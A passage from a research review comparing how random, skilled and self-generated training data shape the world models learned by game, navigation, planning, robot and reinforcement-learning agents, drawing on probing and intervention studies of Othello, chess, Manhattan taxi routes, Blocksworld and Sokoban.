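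Game length again explains much of this. Training a model to treat all legal moves alike doesn't teach it to prefer good ones, so it seldom finishes a game. The human-trained model's games against the random opponent grew from an average of 50 moves to 132. Only 16.7 percentage points of its 91.4 percent failure rate appear in the breakdown by type of failure, and most of the remaining failures probably occurred after move 150. The objective does seem to teach legality at familiar game lengths, but it did worse than next-token prediction at producing a model that can play a whole game without making an illegal move.

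### Board probes and chess moves

The chess models still made some illegal moves even when a probe could recover the board almost perfectly. When Balogh and Jelasity trained the network and the board probe together on 10 million random games, the probe's accuracy rose from 95.5 percent to practically 100, but the share of legal moves on test games barely changed, going from 99.86 to 99.85 percent.

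The board-error opponent was also surprisingly weak. It increased the probe's errors but caused fewer failures than the random opponent against all 12 models trained on random games. Only 2.3 percent of the illegal moves it provoked from the jointly trained human-game model were legal on the board the probe decoded. In the other cases, the network's activations contained enough information to rule out the move it chose.

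The researchers then calculated how a small change in the final-layer activations would affect the board probe's error and the move prediction error. In all 24 models, the direction that most affected one error was almost perpendicular to the direction that most affected the other. They conclude that board probes and move prediction are mostly independent.

This holds for the final layer, where the probes were. A network may have finished using the board by then, so an encoding in the middle layers could still guide its moves. The Othello experiments edited activations in earlier layers and found effects. Balogh and Jelasity made no such edits, so their results are strong evidence against using a final-layer probe to measure rule knowledge, but weaker evidence against the models using a board representation.

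In chess, probes were more accurate on models trained on human games than on models trained on random games, the reverse of the ranking in Othello. Excluding empty squares that the probe correctly identified, accuracy was 60.1 percent for the model trained on 500,000 random games and 74.7 percent for its Millionbase counterpart. It was 88.1 percent for the model trained on 10 million random games and 91.8 percent for the one trained on 16 million Lichess games. But each probe was tested on the kind of game its model was trained on, and pieces in human games are easier to guess because they often stand on customary squares. Without a separate baseline for each kind of game, these scores can't establish which model represents the board better.

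### Human training, unfamiliar positions

Two other chess studies trained models only on positions from human games and tested them on positions unlike those. Neither study includes a model trained on random play, so they can't show which source is better, but they show how well a model trained on human games can generalize.

Walker and Lyons trained networks on about 10 million Lichess games to output the complete position after every move. The board is the training target, so training directly requires the networks to track it. An output counts as correct only if all 75 of its parts are correct, including castling rights and two move counters. The table gives the range for the largest version of each of four network designs, one transformer and three recurrent networks.

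| Test games | Positions entirely right | Games right from start to finish |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 99.95–99.99% | 98.97–99.76% |
| Random, cut to the lengths of human games | 96.60–99.03% | 73.59–89.38% |
| Random, full length | 61.19–81.13% | 4.36–10.83% |

Human games were therefore enough to teach the networks how to update most random positions too. Every combination of starting and ending square in the random games also occurs in training, so unfamiliar moves don't explain the remaining errors. On full-length random games, some of the errors have little to do with chess. One recurrent design, Gated DeltaNet, got all 64 squares right 87 percent of the time but the counters only 66 percent. Its training games averaged about 67 moves, compared with 328 for the full-length random games, so the counters probably often reached values that were rare in training.

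The transformer's accuracy on human games was a poor guide to its accuracy on random games. At about 18 million parameters, it got 99.86 percent of positions right in human games and 92.51 percent in random games of matched length.

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, studied the choice of moves instead. They trained a transformer on about 526 million written-out board positions from human games, each paired with the move that Stockfish ranked best. The model was given the board, so the experiment doesn't test whether it can track the position. The experiment is still relevant to the argument about illegal and bad moves, because the model learned from one excellent move per position and never from a list of legal moves.

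The model chose only legal moves in test positions similar to those in its training data. On positions with more pieces of one type than a game begins with, such as three white queens, 97.2 percent of its choices were legal, even though the researchers had removed all such positions from the training data. The figure was 96.45 percent on rearranged starting positions from a variant called Chess960, and 90.2 percent on artificial boards with up to 15 white knights. On those artificial boards, however, the model found the move preferred by the chess engine Stockfish only 2 percent of the time.

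During training, the model also came to give legal moves in general a higher probability than illegal ones. The loss in any single position doesn't require this, because skilled data don't distinguish bad moves from illegal ones there. A network that sees enough positions can still learn much of the distinction, probably by generalizing across them. A bishop move that is bad on one board is the best move on some other board, whereas a sideways bishop move is never best.

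### The ranking under each test

| Test | Better source | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal predictions in Othello, full datasets | Random | Over a hundred times as many games |
| Illegal predictions in Othello, 20,000 games each | Championship | Each model predicts its own kind of game |
| Compression, distinction and replaced moves in Othello | Random | Unequal datasets and unfamiliar positions for the championship model |
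| Which moves a next-token chess model allows | Random | Counts ruling out a bad move as an error |
| Chess against a random opponent, 500,000 games each | Human per game, neither per move | Different openings |
| Chess against a random or illegal-move opponent, largest datasets | Human | Different openings, dataset sizes and game lengths |

The next-token model trained on 10 million random games was also better at recognizing when a chess game had ended. It did so in 68 percent of finished games, compared with 31 percent for the model trained on Lichess games. Resignations in the Lichess games can't fully explain this gap, because the Stockfish games all end according to the rules and the model trained on them recognized the end of only 25 percent.

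The evidence that models learn the rules better from random play than from skilled play is strongest when the data are plentiful and the test covers either all legal moves or positions that skilled players avoid. The claim fails for Othello models trained on small datasets and tested on familiar games, and for large chess models judged by whether they can finish a game legally. Even the Othello results that support the claim come from random datasets far larger than the championship ones. None of these studies trained models on equal numbers of random and skilled games and then tested both models on the same positions from both kinds of game, so they cannot separate the effect of how the games were played from the effects of dataset size and choice of test.

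## Breadth of routes, demonstrations and rule sets

The board-game studies changed skill, breadth and dataset size together. The Manhattan taxi models separate these factors a little better, because two of the three logs came from competent drivers and one of those two had many more routes than the other.

### Three ways through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues built the shortest-path log from about 3.4 million real taxi rides in early 2014. For the noisy log, they recomputed the paths under 50 random traffic patterns and removed duplicates, which left about ten routes for each route in the shortest-path log. They generated the random walks without using the real rides. Each walk started at a random intersection and took random legal turns for up to about 100 steps, and its endpoint became its destination.

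The researchers trained a small and a large network on each log and kept the one that better predicted held-out rides.

| | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training rides | 2.9 million | 31 million | 91 million |
| Training tokens | 120 million | 1.7 billion | 4.7 billion |
| Passes through the data | Until overfitting | 5 | 1 |
| Network parameters | 89.3 million | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion |
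| Accuracy of position probe | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Compression precision | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction precision | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Distinction recall | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |

All three models looked good on simpler tests. Their top predictions were legal nearly 100 percent of the time, and 96 to 99 percent of their complete routes were legal. The shortest-path model found the true shortest path for 97 percent of new pairs of addresses.

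The probe accuracy of 0.91 seems to conflict with the later finding by Beckmann and colleagues that a probe could reliably decode the position at only 12.7 percent of intersections. One likely explanation is that the 0.91 is an average over rides, which gives busy intersections more weight.

These scores are further evidence against the amount of training data as the explanation for the random-walk model's lead. The noisy-path model had about ten times as many rides as the shortest-path model but did about equally well. Over five passes through its data, the noisy-path model also processed more tokens than the random-walk model, about 8.4 billion compared with 4.7 billion.

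The noisy log added breadth with little loss of skill, and this didn't help either. But its routes all still head for their destinations. Apart from ties, each intersection has only one best turn toward a given address, so shortest-path rides to that address can use at most 4,579 of the city's 9,846 streets, or 47 percent, however many rides there are. Noisy routes can exceed this limit, but they still leave out most turns in the wrong direction.

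The shortest-path log contains over 11,000 turns per street on average, and whether a turn is legal doesn't depend on the destination. A model could therefore, in principle, have learned most of the map from these rides. But it could also predict the rides well without representing the legal turns that leave the shortest route.

### Detours

Vafa and colleagues then replaced some of each model's turns with random legal ones that still left a route to the destination. The table shows the share of rides the models completed legally.

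| Turns replaced | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% | 74% |

A shortest-path ride has about 38 turns, so replacing 1 percent of turns changes at least one turn in roughly a third of rides. About a third of the rides failed, so a single detour was usually enough to make the shortest-path model fail.

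The random-walk model was much more robust, but it had not learned a coherent map. The researchers reconstructed the streets implied by 6,400 of its routes, and some ran in impossible directions or passed over other streets. When they added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate, the reconstructed map was much closer to the real one, so occasional slips alone don't explain the model's errors.

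### What else differs between the taxi logs

The random-walk log is also the largest, and its rides start anywhere in Manhattan instead of where taxis pick up passengers. The tests also favor it, because the histories in the compression and distinction tests come from random walks and detours are random turns.

The gap was much smaller on a task that resembled none of the logs. When Vafa and colleagues asked for routes between randomly chosen intersections, about 25 percent of the shortest-path model's routes were illegal, compared with 35 percent for the noisy-path model and 20 percent for the random-walk model. Random walks seldom end far from where they start, so the random-walk model's training data probably included few routes to distant destinations.

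Some of the low scores may also reflect accurate prediction of the drivers. As explained earlier, a perfect predictor of shortest paths would have imperfect distinction recall. The noisy log could lower compression precision, because a ride's earlier turns are evidence of which of the 50 traffic patterns it follows.

The scores also depend on the probability threshold. With a threshold of one in a million instead of 1 percent, the shortest-path model's compression precision was 0.70, and the random-walk model's distinction recall fell to 0.11, the lowest of the three models. The random-walk model still had the highest compression precision at every threshold tested.

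Breadth also remains confounded with low skill in the random-walk log. A log of competent drivers recovering from random detours would separate the two.

### Equal numbers of plans

A study of planning puzzles removed the difference in dataset size. Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026), in *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, trained the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct further on written plans. In one puzzle, Blocksworld, an arm rearranges stacks of three to five blocks. In the other, Logistics, an airplane delivers packages. Each example lists a goal, a starting state and a series of legal actions that leads to the goal. The plans came from three sources:

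- A search program looked for efficient plans.
- A random walk took two to five legal actions, and the state it reached became the goal.
- A cycle-free random walk worked the same way but never returned to a state it had already visited.

The researchers cut all three sets to the same number of plans, about 22,000 for Blocksworld and 16,000 for Logistics. All the models trained on these sets reached the goal in at least 97 percent of new problems of the same size as those in training.

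They then stopped each model partway through a plan and checked whether it gave every legal next action a higher probability than every illegal one. They also tested the Blocksworld models on larger problems.

| Training plans | Legal actions all ranked first (Blocksworld / Logistics) | Goals reached (6 / 8 blocks) | Plans fully legal (6 / 8 blocks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walks | 80% / 82% | 0% / 0% | 72% / 55% |
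| Cycle-free random walks | 36% / 33% | 53% / 6% | 53% / 14% |
| Efficient plans | 9% / 4% | 59% / 14% | 64% / 23% |

Emami and colleagues conclude that broader coverage helps a model recover the rules. The ranking test doesn't quite support this, because training on cycle-free walks led to much lower scores than training on ordinary ones, even though the cycle-free walks were designed to cover more states. The researchers suggest this may be because cycle-free walks leave out some legal actions. An arm that has just picked up a block can legally put it back, but it never does so in a cycle-free walk. A perfect predictor of these walks would therefore give that action no more probability than an illegal one.

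On larger problems, the random-walk model still wrote mostly legal plans but never reached a goal. It had learned which actions are allowed but not how to use them to build a taller stack. The short training walks may partly explain both results, because larger stacks need longer plans and a plan that stops early has fewer chances to break a rule. The small difference in goals reached between the other two models means little, because the efficient-plan model's results varied widely between training runs.

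Linear probes separated legal from illegal actions almost perfectly in all three models, even on the larger problems. This includes the models trained on efficient plans, which almost never ranked the legal actions correctly. But Gemma had already been trained on a great deal of text and code, and every probe scored near the maximum, so the scores can't show which plans the model learned most from. In the random-walk models, probes for individual facts about the state could detect whether the arm was empty but did poorly on which block was on top of which. The study has no interventions, so it doesn't show whether the models use any of this information.

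### Measuring quality and coverage

*A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* gives formulas for the measures of quality and coverage introduced earlier. The trajectory quality of a dataset *D* is

TQ(*D*) = (*g*(*D*) − *g*(*D*_random)) / (*g*(*D*_expert) − *g*(*D*_random)),

where *g* is the average return. A random policy therefore scores 0, and the best policy found by online training scores 1. State-action coverage is

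SACo(*D*) = *u*(*D*) / *u*(*D*_ref),

where *u* counts distinct pairs of state and action. The reference dataset records everything an online learner did during its training.

The count is a simple stand-in for entropy, *H*, which also reflects how evenly the policy visits the pairs. If a policy visits eight pairs equally often, the effective number of pairs, *e*^*H*, is eight. If it spends 93 percent of its time on one pair and 1 percent on each of the others, the effective number is only about 1.5, but the count is still eight. SACo coverage can therefore include states that hardly ever appear in a learner's training data.

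The study created 150 datasets with five kinds of behavior policy. Expert data had high quality and low coverage, while random data and a mixture of 80 percent random and 20 percent expert data had low quality and high coverage. The full training history of an online learner balanced the two well, and most algorithms did well on it. Quality and coverage thus tend to trade off when a single fixed policy collects the data, which helps explain why so few experiments separate them. In games with very many players, *Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games* (2024) found that coverage predicted performance better than trajectory quality, except for extreme datasets such as purely expert or purely random ones.

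Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data*, let simulated robots explore without a task or rewards. They then calculated the reward each recorded step would have earned on a given task and trained an offline learner on the trajectories with these rewards added. This meant the same trajectories could be reused to train for different tasks.

For a two-legged walker, a learner trained on exploratory data performed 106 percent better, averaged over standing, walking, running and flipping, than one trained on data recorded while an agent learned to stand. A mixture with only a quarter exploratory data worked nearly as well on new tasks as exploratory data alone.

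As expected, behavior cloning failed on the exploratory data, because it copies the explorer's actions and the explorer wasn't pursuing any of these tasks. TD3, which estimates the future reward of actions, benefited most. More exploration was not always better. With a robot arm, random actions produced better data than any of the exploration methods, which moved the arm into positions far from any reward. These experiments, too, measured only performance.

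### Robot demonstrations

Research on robots has mostly found that varied demonstrations help more than repeated ones. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) reported that adding environments and objects improved a policy more than adding demonstrations of each.

*Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways of choosing a tenth of a large robot dataset for pretraining. The researchers pretrained a model on each tenth, then trained all three on the same target tasks, such as pouring water and making a sandwich. The model pretrained on a tenth of the settings scored 0.33 out of 1, and the one pretrained on the tenth of tasks most relevant to the targets scored 0.36. The model pretrained on a tenth of the recordings from every task scored 0.46, even though fewer of its recordings contained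 the skills that the targets required.

However, variety among demonstrators could also hurt performance. People perform the same movement at different speeds, which makes the next action harder to predict. When Shi and colleagues removed differences in speed but kept differences in path, performance improved by 15 percent, about the same gain as from using 2.5 times as much pretraining data.

Among robot experiments, *Discover, Learn, and Reinforce* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to varying breadth while holding skill constant. It used reinforcement learning to generate demonstrations of 90 simulated tasks. An ordinary learner tended to settle on one way of doing each task, while the paper's method learned up to three, such as turning a book clockwise or counterclockwise to fit it into a holder. With datasets of about the same size, pretraining on the varied demonstrations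 raised average success on new tasks from 9.42 to 16.72 percent for the model OpenVLA and from 13.45 to 16.45 percent for π0. Both learners were trained to succeed, so a difference in their skill is unlikely to explain the gains, but the models' success rates were low throughout.

Breadth matters most when it separates variables that otherwise go together. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) traces misleading correlations to robot collections that combine several narrow datasets with large differences between them. *LangForce* (2026) describes a clear case. If every kitchen scene in the data comes with the same instruction, the scene already reveals the instruction, and

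I(action; instruction | scene) ≤ H(instruction | scene) ≈ 0.

A model can then ignore the instructions without increasing its training loss. The paper suggests collecting more demonstrations in scenes where several instructions are possible. As with new CoinRun layouts, adding kitchens would not help if each had its own fixed instruction.

The training target may also affect how much a model gains from variety. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) proposes that a model trained only to predict actions has trouble learning from varied demonstrations because it has to infer indirectly how the world works. The paper's model, DreamZero, also predicts future states of the world. The researchers collected about 500 hours of deliberately varied demonstrations for it in 22 environments.

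These robot studies all measure performance, so they don't show whether varied demonstrations lead to better representations of objects and their positions. *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States* (2025) probed OpenVLA's layers and, at most of them, could read relations between objects and the progress of actions with over 90 percent accuracy. But most of these relations hardly changed in the data. The stove, for example, was always off, so the researchers had to leave it out. They acknowledge that this lack of variety made the probing task much easier.

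### Several rule sets in one model

Training data can also be broad in the rules they follow. Chawla and colleagues trained small transformers on pairs of Othello-like games, with 20 million move sequences from each game. The input never states which game a sequence comes from. They paired ordinary Othello with three variants:

- NoMidFlip has the same rules for legal moves, but only the two outermost discs of a trapped line change color.
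- DelFlank removes trapped discs from the board, and a player may move next to any disc of their own color.
- Iago is ordinary Othello with scrambled names for the squares.

Early in a game, the moves often fit both sets of rules. The best prediction for the next move *x* after a history *s* is then a weighted average,

P(*x* | *s*) = Σ P(*g* | *s*) · 1[*x* is legal in *g*] / N_g(*s*),

where the sum runs over the two games *g* and N_g(*s*) is the number of legal moves in game *g*. For example, suppose both games are equally likely, one allows ten moves and the other eight. A move that is legal in both should get a probability of 0.05 + 0.0625 = 0.1125. To predict this well, a model has to keep track of two boards.

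The models predicted almost as well as models trained on a single game, and they did not represent the two boards separately. In the model for Othello and NoMidFlip, the directions that encode the two boards had a cosine similarity of about 0.95 in the early and late layers, where 1 means identical. For DelFlank, the similarity was about 0.67, and rotating one set of directions to match the other raised it above 0.90 in most layers. Random directions reached 0.68 after such a rotation, so the rotation itself explains some of the match, but not all of it. For Iago, rotation raised the similarity from 0.03 to 0.98.

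Interventions also support the view that the games share a board representation. Editing a board with the other game's probe changed the predicted moves nearly as effectively as using the correct probe. The DelFlank result is more informative because the probes in the other comparison had almost identical directions, so they would be expected to have similar effects.

The encodings differed mainly where the two games' rules lead to different boards. Empty squares were encoded in nearly the same way for Othello and NoMidFlip, because a disc never leaves the board in either game. For the other states, the more often the two games gave a square different colors, the more its encodings differed. By the last layer, the frequency of these color differences accounted for 95 percent of the variation between squares.

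A small group of components in the fourth and fifth of the eight layers determines which rules the model applies. Before these components were steered, the model gave Othello moves 48 percent of the probability it assigned to moves legal in only one of the two games. Steering them toward Othello raised this share to 68 percent, and steering them toward NoMidFlip lowered it to 1 percent.

Whether the model keeps a second board depends on how long the rules stay ambiguous in the training games. Othello and NoMidFlip games often remain hard to tell apart for many moves. But of 20 million random DelFlank games, only about 19,500 should still be legal in Othello at move 5, and about 19 at move 10. When Chawla and colleagues tested longer sequences that were legal in both Othello and DelFlank, a probe in the fifth layer read the Othello board with about 99 percent accuracy but the DelFlank board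 with only 67 percent. Steering the second layer toward DelFlank raised the DelFlank accuracy to 77 percent.

This fits the earlier calculation that ignoring a variable adds little error if the variable rarely matters. The DelFlank board is still well defined in these long sequences, but a model almost never needs it to predict the training data. All the mixtures contained equal shares of two games, so the experiments don't show how rare a rule set can be before a model stops learning it.

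## Agents that generate their own training data

The taxi logs and game records were complete before any model trained on them, but in online reinforcement learning, the agent keeps producing new data as it learns. As the agent gets better at its task, it usually becomes more predictable, and the situations it learns to avoid disappear from its data.

### How success narrows the data

In the Frozen T-Maze, where an agent has to match its goal to a signal it saw at the start, the loop runs as follows:

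1. The agent first moves almost at random. Its location reveals little about the signal, so it can only predict the reward if it remembers the signal.
2. Training makes rewarded actions more likely, and the agent settles on one path for each signal.
3. Nearly all new trajectories follow those two paths, along which the location reveals the signal.
4. Further training on these trajectories gives the network no reason to keep using the signal after the first move, and it may lose what it learned earlier.

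The third step can happen quickly. If an agent makes 10 percent of its moves at random, 57 percent of its eight-move episodes contain at least one random move. That share falls to 8 percent when 1 percent of moves are random, and to below 1 percent when 0.1 percent are.

Suau and colleagues used three grid worlds to test whether agents develop such habits, with 10 random seeds for each world. They trained agents in the normal version of each world and regularly tested them in a version that forced them off their usual route.

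| World | What the agent can ignore on its usual route | What changes in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen T-Maze | The signal, after the first move | Ice makes the agent slip from one path to the other |
| Key2Door | Whether it has picked up the key, once it is on the way to the door | The agent starts near the door, without the key |
| Diversion | Which row it is in | A sign forces it into the other row |

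The study compared proximal policy optimization (PPO) with deep Q-networks (DQN). PPO is on-policy, which means that it learns only from trajectories of the current policy. DQN is off-policy. It stores past experiences in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it, so its training data mixes old and new behavior.

In all three worlds, PPO's test performance rose along with its training performance, then fell once the agent had committed to a route. DQN stayed optimal in both versions long after it had settled on the best policy. DQN lost this advantage when its buffer held 10,000 experiences instead of 100,000.

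The exploration schedule helps explain why buffer size matters so much. The share of moves that DQN made at random fell from 1 to 0 over the first 20,000 steps. The small buffer therefore held no random moves after step 30,000, whereas the large one would have kept some until step 120,000. The training settings suggest that the runs lasted only about 100,000 steps, in which case the large buffer never discarded anything. Its old data protected DQN, which might have lost that protection in a longer run.

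Continued exploration can substitute for old data. In the Frozen T-Maze, DQN with the small buffer recovered when it kept making 10 percent of its moves at random. PPO's test performance no longer declined when random actions replaced 20 percent of its choices. The same changes helped in Diversion but not in Key2Door.

The difference probably comes from how many random moves an agent needs to reach an informative situation. A single slip can take an agent off its route in the T-Maze or Diversion, but in the corridor, an agent that starts near the key has to move the wrong way several times to reach the door without the key. Suau later calculated that, in a slightly different version of the corridor, an agent that chose the best action 90 percent of the time had the key on 99.9 percent of its visits to the cell before the door. Random actions broaden coverage mostly around the usual route,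 and they can also be dangerous or change which policy is best.

These tests measure behavior. To check that the signal was responsible for it, Suau and colleagues swapped green for purple in the PPO agent's remembered observations and measured how much its action probabilities changed. After 10,000 training steps, the swap had a large effect near the end of the upper path. By 100,000 steps, it had a strong effect at the start but almost none near the end, so the agent was no longer acting on the signal after setting off. The activations might still contain the signal, since it remains in the network's input, but nobody trained a probe to check.

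Narrow experience also affects explicit models of the environment. MuZero is a game-playing program that plans with a model it learns from its own games. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) reports that this model predicted values less accurately for sequences of actions that MuZero's behavior policy was unlikely to take. The pattern held across environments and stages of training. Such a model is least reliable for the actions a planner would most need to evaluate to change its policy substantially.

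### Learning from advantages

Suau's 2025 paper argues that the habit also depends on how an agent weights its experiences. Policy-gradient methods, such as PPO, change the probability of each action the agent took in proportion to a weight. One possible weight is the action's value Q(*s*, *a*), which is the expected total reward after taking action *a* in state *s*. Another is its advantage,

A(*s*, *a*) = Q(*s*, *a*) − V(*s*),

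where V(*s*) is the average value of the state under the current policy. Subtracting V does not change the update on average, but makes it less noisy.

With finite samples, the subtraction has another effect. Suppose the agent's representation Φ merges several states, so that V is an average over all of them. Suau proves that

A_Φ(*s*, *a*) = (1 − P(*s*, *a* | Φ(*s*))) × (Q(*s*, *a*) − Q̃),

where P is the probability of this state and action among all those that look the same to the agent, and Q̃ is the average value of the others. The more common a combination becomes, the closer the first factor gets to zero.

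The table shows the effect in Key2Door for an agent that represents only its location and is standing in the cell before the door. Moving right opens the door if the agent has the key. The value of moving right is always 1 with the key and 0 without it.

| Probability of choosing the best action | Visits with the key | Advantage of moving right with the key | Advantage of moving right without it |
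|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 83.2% | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 0.7 | 98.2% | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 0.9 | 99.9% | 0.006 | −0.994 |

If the weights are values, every successful visit to this location keeps pushing the agent just as strongly to move right, and a failed visit has a weight of zero. If the weights are advantages, routine successes soon have weights near zero, while a rare failure pushes the agent strongly away from moving right.

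Suau trained agents on either values or advantages in the same three worlds, again with 10 seeds. With PPO, agents trained on advantages did well both on and off their usual routes, while agents trained on values did poorly off their usual routes. Suau reports similar results for REINFORCE, a simpler policy-gradient method.

Normalization is a plausible explanation for why PPO failed in the earlier experiments even though it normally uses advantages. Most implementations normalize the advantages in each batch to a standard size, which undoes the scaling. When Suau normalized them, PPO again failed off its usual route in Key2Door. Larger batches, which are more likely to include rare situations, helped agents trained on values in Key2Door and Diversion but had little effect in the T-Maze.

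Swapping the signal gave matching results. After 100,000 steps in the T-Maze, agents trained on values ignored the signal except at the start, while those trained on advantages responded to it throughout. But the agents trained on advantages also kept using a variety of routes, so their better performance may come partly from broader data as well as from the weights. Training both kinds of agent on the same trajectories would separate the two effects. Suau draws no conclusions about more complex environments. The proof also assumes that the agent estimates Q from actual returns for the full state, without the simplified representation.

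### What self-play teaches a chess network

In self-play, the opponent improves along with the agent, so the data keep changing even after the agent has learned to beat its earlier versions. AlphaZero learned chess this way, without any human games. Its network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move (the policy) and an expected result (the value). A tree search uses these outputs to choose moves, and the network then trains on the search's choices and the results of the games.

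McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, followed the network through a million training steps. AlphaZero's buffer held the last million positions, a small number compared with the whole run. At 4,096 positions per step, training used up the initial random games in fewer than 250 steps. AlphaZero therefore had to keep producing variety, which it did by adding noise to the network's move probabilities and choosing the first thirty moves of each game (fifteen per player) partly at random.

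The range of first moves still narrowed during training. The untrained network gave the 20 possible first moves roughly equal probability, an entropy of 4.32 bits. After a million steps, three training runs had entropies of 2.76 to 3.02 bits, equivalent to about seven or eight equally likely moves. Recorded human play instead became more varied, with entropy rising from 0.33 bits for games before 1800 to 1.87 bits at the end of the twentieth century.

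When an agent trains on its own games, chance can affect which moves it comes to prefer. In one well-known position of the Ruy Lopez opening, two of four training runs gave one reply a probability of about 90 percent, and the other two gave a different reply 86 to 89 percent. Chess theorists consider the two replies about equally good. Agents that learn the same game to a high standard can therefore generate different training data.

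McGrath and colleagues trained linear probes at every layer and at many stages of training to see which chess concepts the network learned and when. The concepts ranged from whether a player can capture the queen to the chess engine Stockfish's overall evaluation of the position. All probes used positions from the same collection of human games, so changes in their scores reflect changes in the network and not in AlphaZero's games. They also fitted a simple formula that predicted the network's value output from several concepts, to see which ones it tracked.

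| Training steps | What changed | Where the researchers measured it |
|---|---|---|
| From 16,000 | Evaluation begins to follow material (which pieces each side has) | Value output |
| From about 32,000 | Many concepts become easier to decode | Activations |
| From about 32,000 | Evaluation also follows king safety, threats and mobility | Value output |
| 25,000–60,000 | Standard openings replace nearly uniform choices | Move probabilities |
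| From 64,000 | Probes explain over 75 percent of the variance in Stockfish's evaluation by the tenth of 20 layers | Activations |
| About 128,000 | Piece values approach those in chess textbooks | Value output |

The finding that material comes first is therefore about the network's output. The number of pieces is easy to decode from the board, so a probe could read each side's count even before training. The network had to learn how much the pieces matter. Former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, who compared games from different stages of training before seeing these results, also thought that material came first and king safety later.

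The probes can decode many human concepts from a network that has never seen a human game, but McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show the network uses them. Some concepts, including threats, were easier to decode from early layers than from late ones. The network may use these concepts in intermediate calculations and then discard them, or later layers may encode them in a way that a linear probe can't decode.

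*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) studied AlphaZero in the board game Hex, using probes and tests of whether the program could use a concept to win. By the end of training, it could use every winning pattern tested. But in 25 percent of the tests for a different kind of concept, it still made moves that could not affect the result. A player who understands the game better can avoid such moves, but doing so isn't always necessary to win. Self-play rewards winning, so it does little to make a network act on concepts that don't change who wins.

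Probes for human concepts also can't find concepts that humans have no name for. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) searched AlphaZero's activations for concepts without using human labels. It kept only those that another network could learn and that seemed new when AlphaZero's games were compared with human games, then tested them with four leading grandmasters. This suggests that self-play can lead to variables that people would not know from human games, but it doesn't show that a network trained on human games lacks them.

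### Networks trained on human games

Maia-2 is a chess network trained to predict human moves from the position and the players' ratings. In *Maia-2* (2024), its top prediction matched the human move 53.3 percent of the time, averaged over three skill groups. Versions of Leela, an open-source counterpart of AlphaZero, matched it about 44 percent of the time. They matched masters' moves more often (47 to 49 percent) than weaker players' (about 40 percent), as expected of a program that looks for the best move. These figures compare only the moves the networks choose, not what they represent internally.

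Maia-2's internal states contain many of the same kinds of concepts as AlphaZero's. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes for 172 concepts, such as threats to particular pieces. The probes averaged about 96 percent accuracy, with little change between the lowest and highest rating settings. They were tested on positions where Maia-2 blunders at low settings and plays the best move at high ones, so the probes could still decode the concepts when the network chose a bad move.

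The earlier Maia-2 paper found that probes for Stockfish's overall evaluation performed better at higher ratings, while probes for simple facts, such as whether the queen can be captured, did not. The two results are compatible if the rating setting affects how the network weighs facts about the board more than whether it encodes them.

Jiao and colleagues also intervened on Maia-2, which at its lowest settings chose the best move in 14.4 percent of these positions. Retraining only the final layer raised this to 82.8 percent, so the earlier layers still contained enough information to find most of the best moves. However, the researchers had selected positions that the network could already solve at high settings. Amplifying internal features related to the relevant concept, without retraining, raised the figure to 42.7 percent, while amplifying random features raised it to 16.3 percent.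 This is better evidence that the concepts can influence the network's choice of move.

A network trained to imitate players of mixed skill can therefore encode what strong play requires, even when it is imitating a weak player. But besides the players' moves, Maia-2's training targets included the legal moves, the piece captured and the result of the game, which may have taught it some of these concepts directly. The AlphaZero and Maia-2 studies also used different concepts, positions and scores, so we can't compare their results to determine whether self-play or imitation leads to better representations.

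### Plans inside a model-free agent

The clearest evidence that self-generated data can teach a model variables that causally affect its behavior comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent pushes four boxes onto four targets. The agent can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a model-free agent, which has no separate component for predicting the effects of its actions. The agent practiced for 250 million steps. Its recurrent network stores 32 numbers per layer for each of the board's 64 squares.

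The researchers trained probes to predict two things about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either answer can be "never". These variables describe the agent's future behavior, so they aren't visible on the board. Probes on the network's activations predicted them far better than probes on the board itself. Together, the predictions from the network's activations formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before its first move.

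To test whether the agent uses these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's "never" direction to the activations for squares on the short route, and the probe's direction for the first step of the long route to the activations at the start of that route. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

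| Plan changed | Success with probe directions, by layer | Success with random directions, by layer |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own path | 90–99% | 28–34% |
| The path of a box | 56–81% | 4–32% |

The plans also appeared during training at about the time the agent began to benefit from extra waiting time. A follow-up, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), reads the plan from parts of the network's state without a probe, which makes it unlikely that the probes computed the plan themselves.

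This agent learned a plan whereas the T-Maze agents learned a habit, probably because every Sokoban level has a different layout. As the agent improves, its trajectories become more skillful, but the same square calls for different moves in different levels, so no fixed link between location and the right move develops. Varying the environment may therefore have some of the same effect as exploration in a single maze. Bush and colleagues did not vary the number of training levels, so this explanation remains untested. Varied levels also don't separate two variables that occur together in every level, as the CoinRun results showed.

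### Language models lose variety

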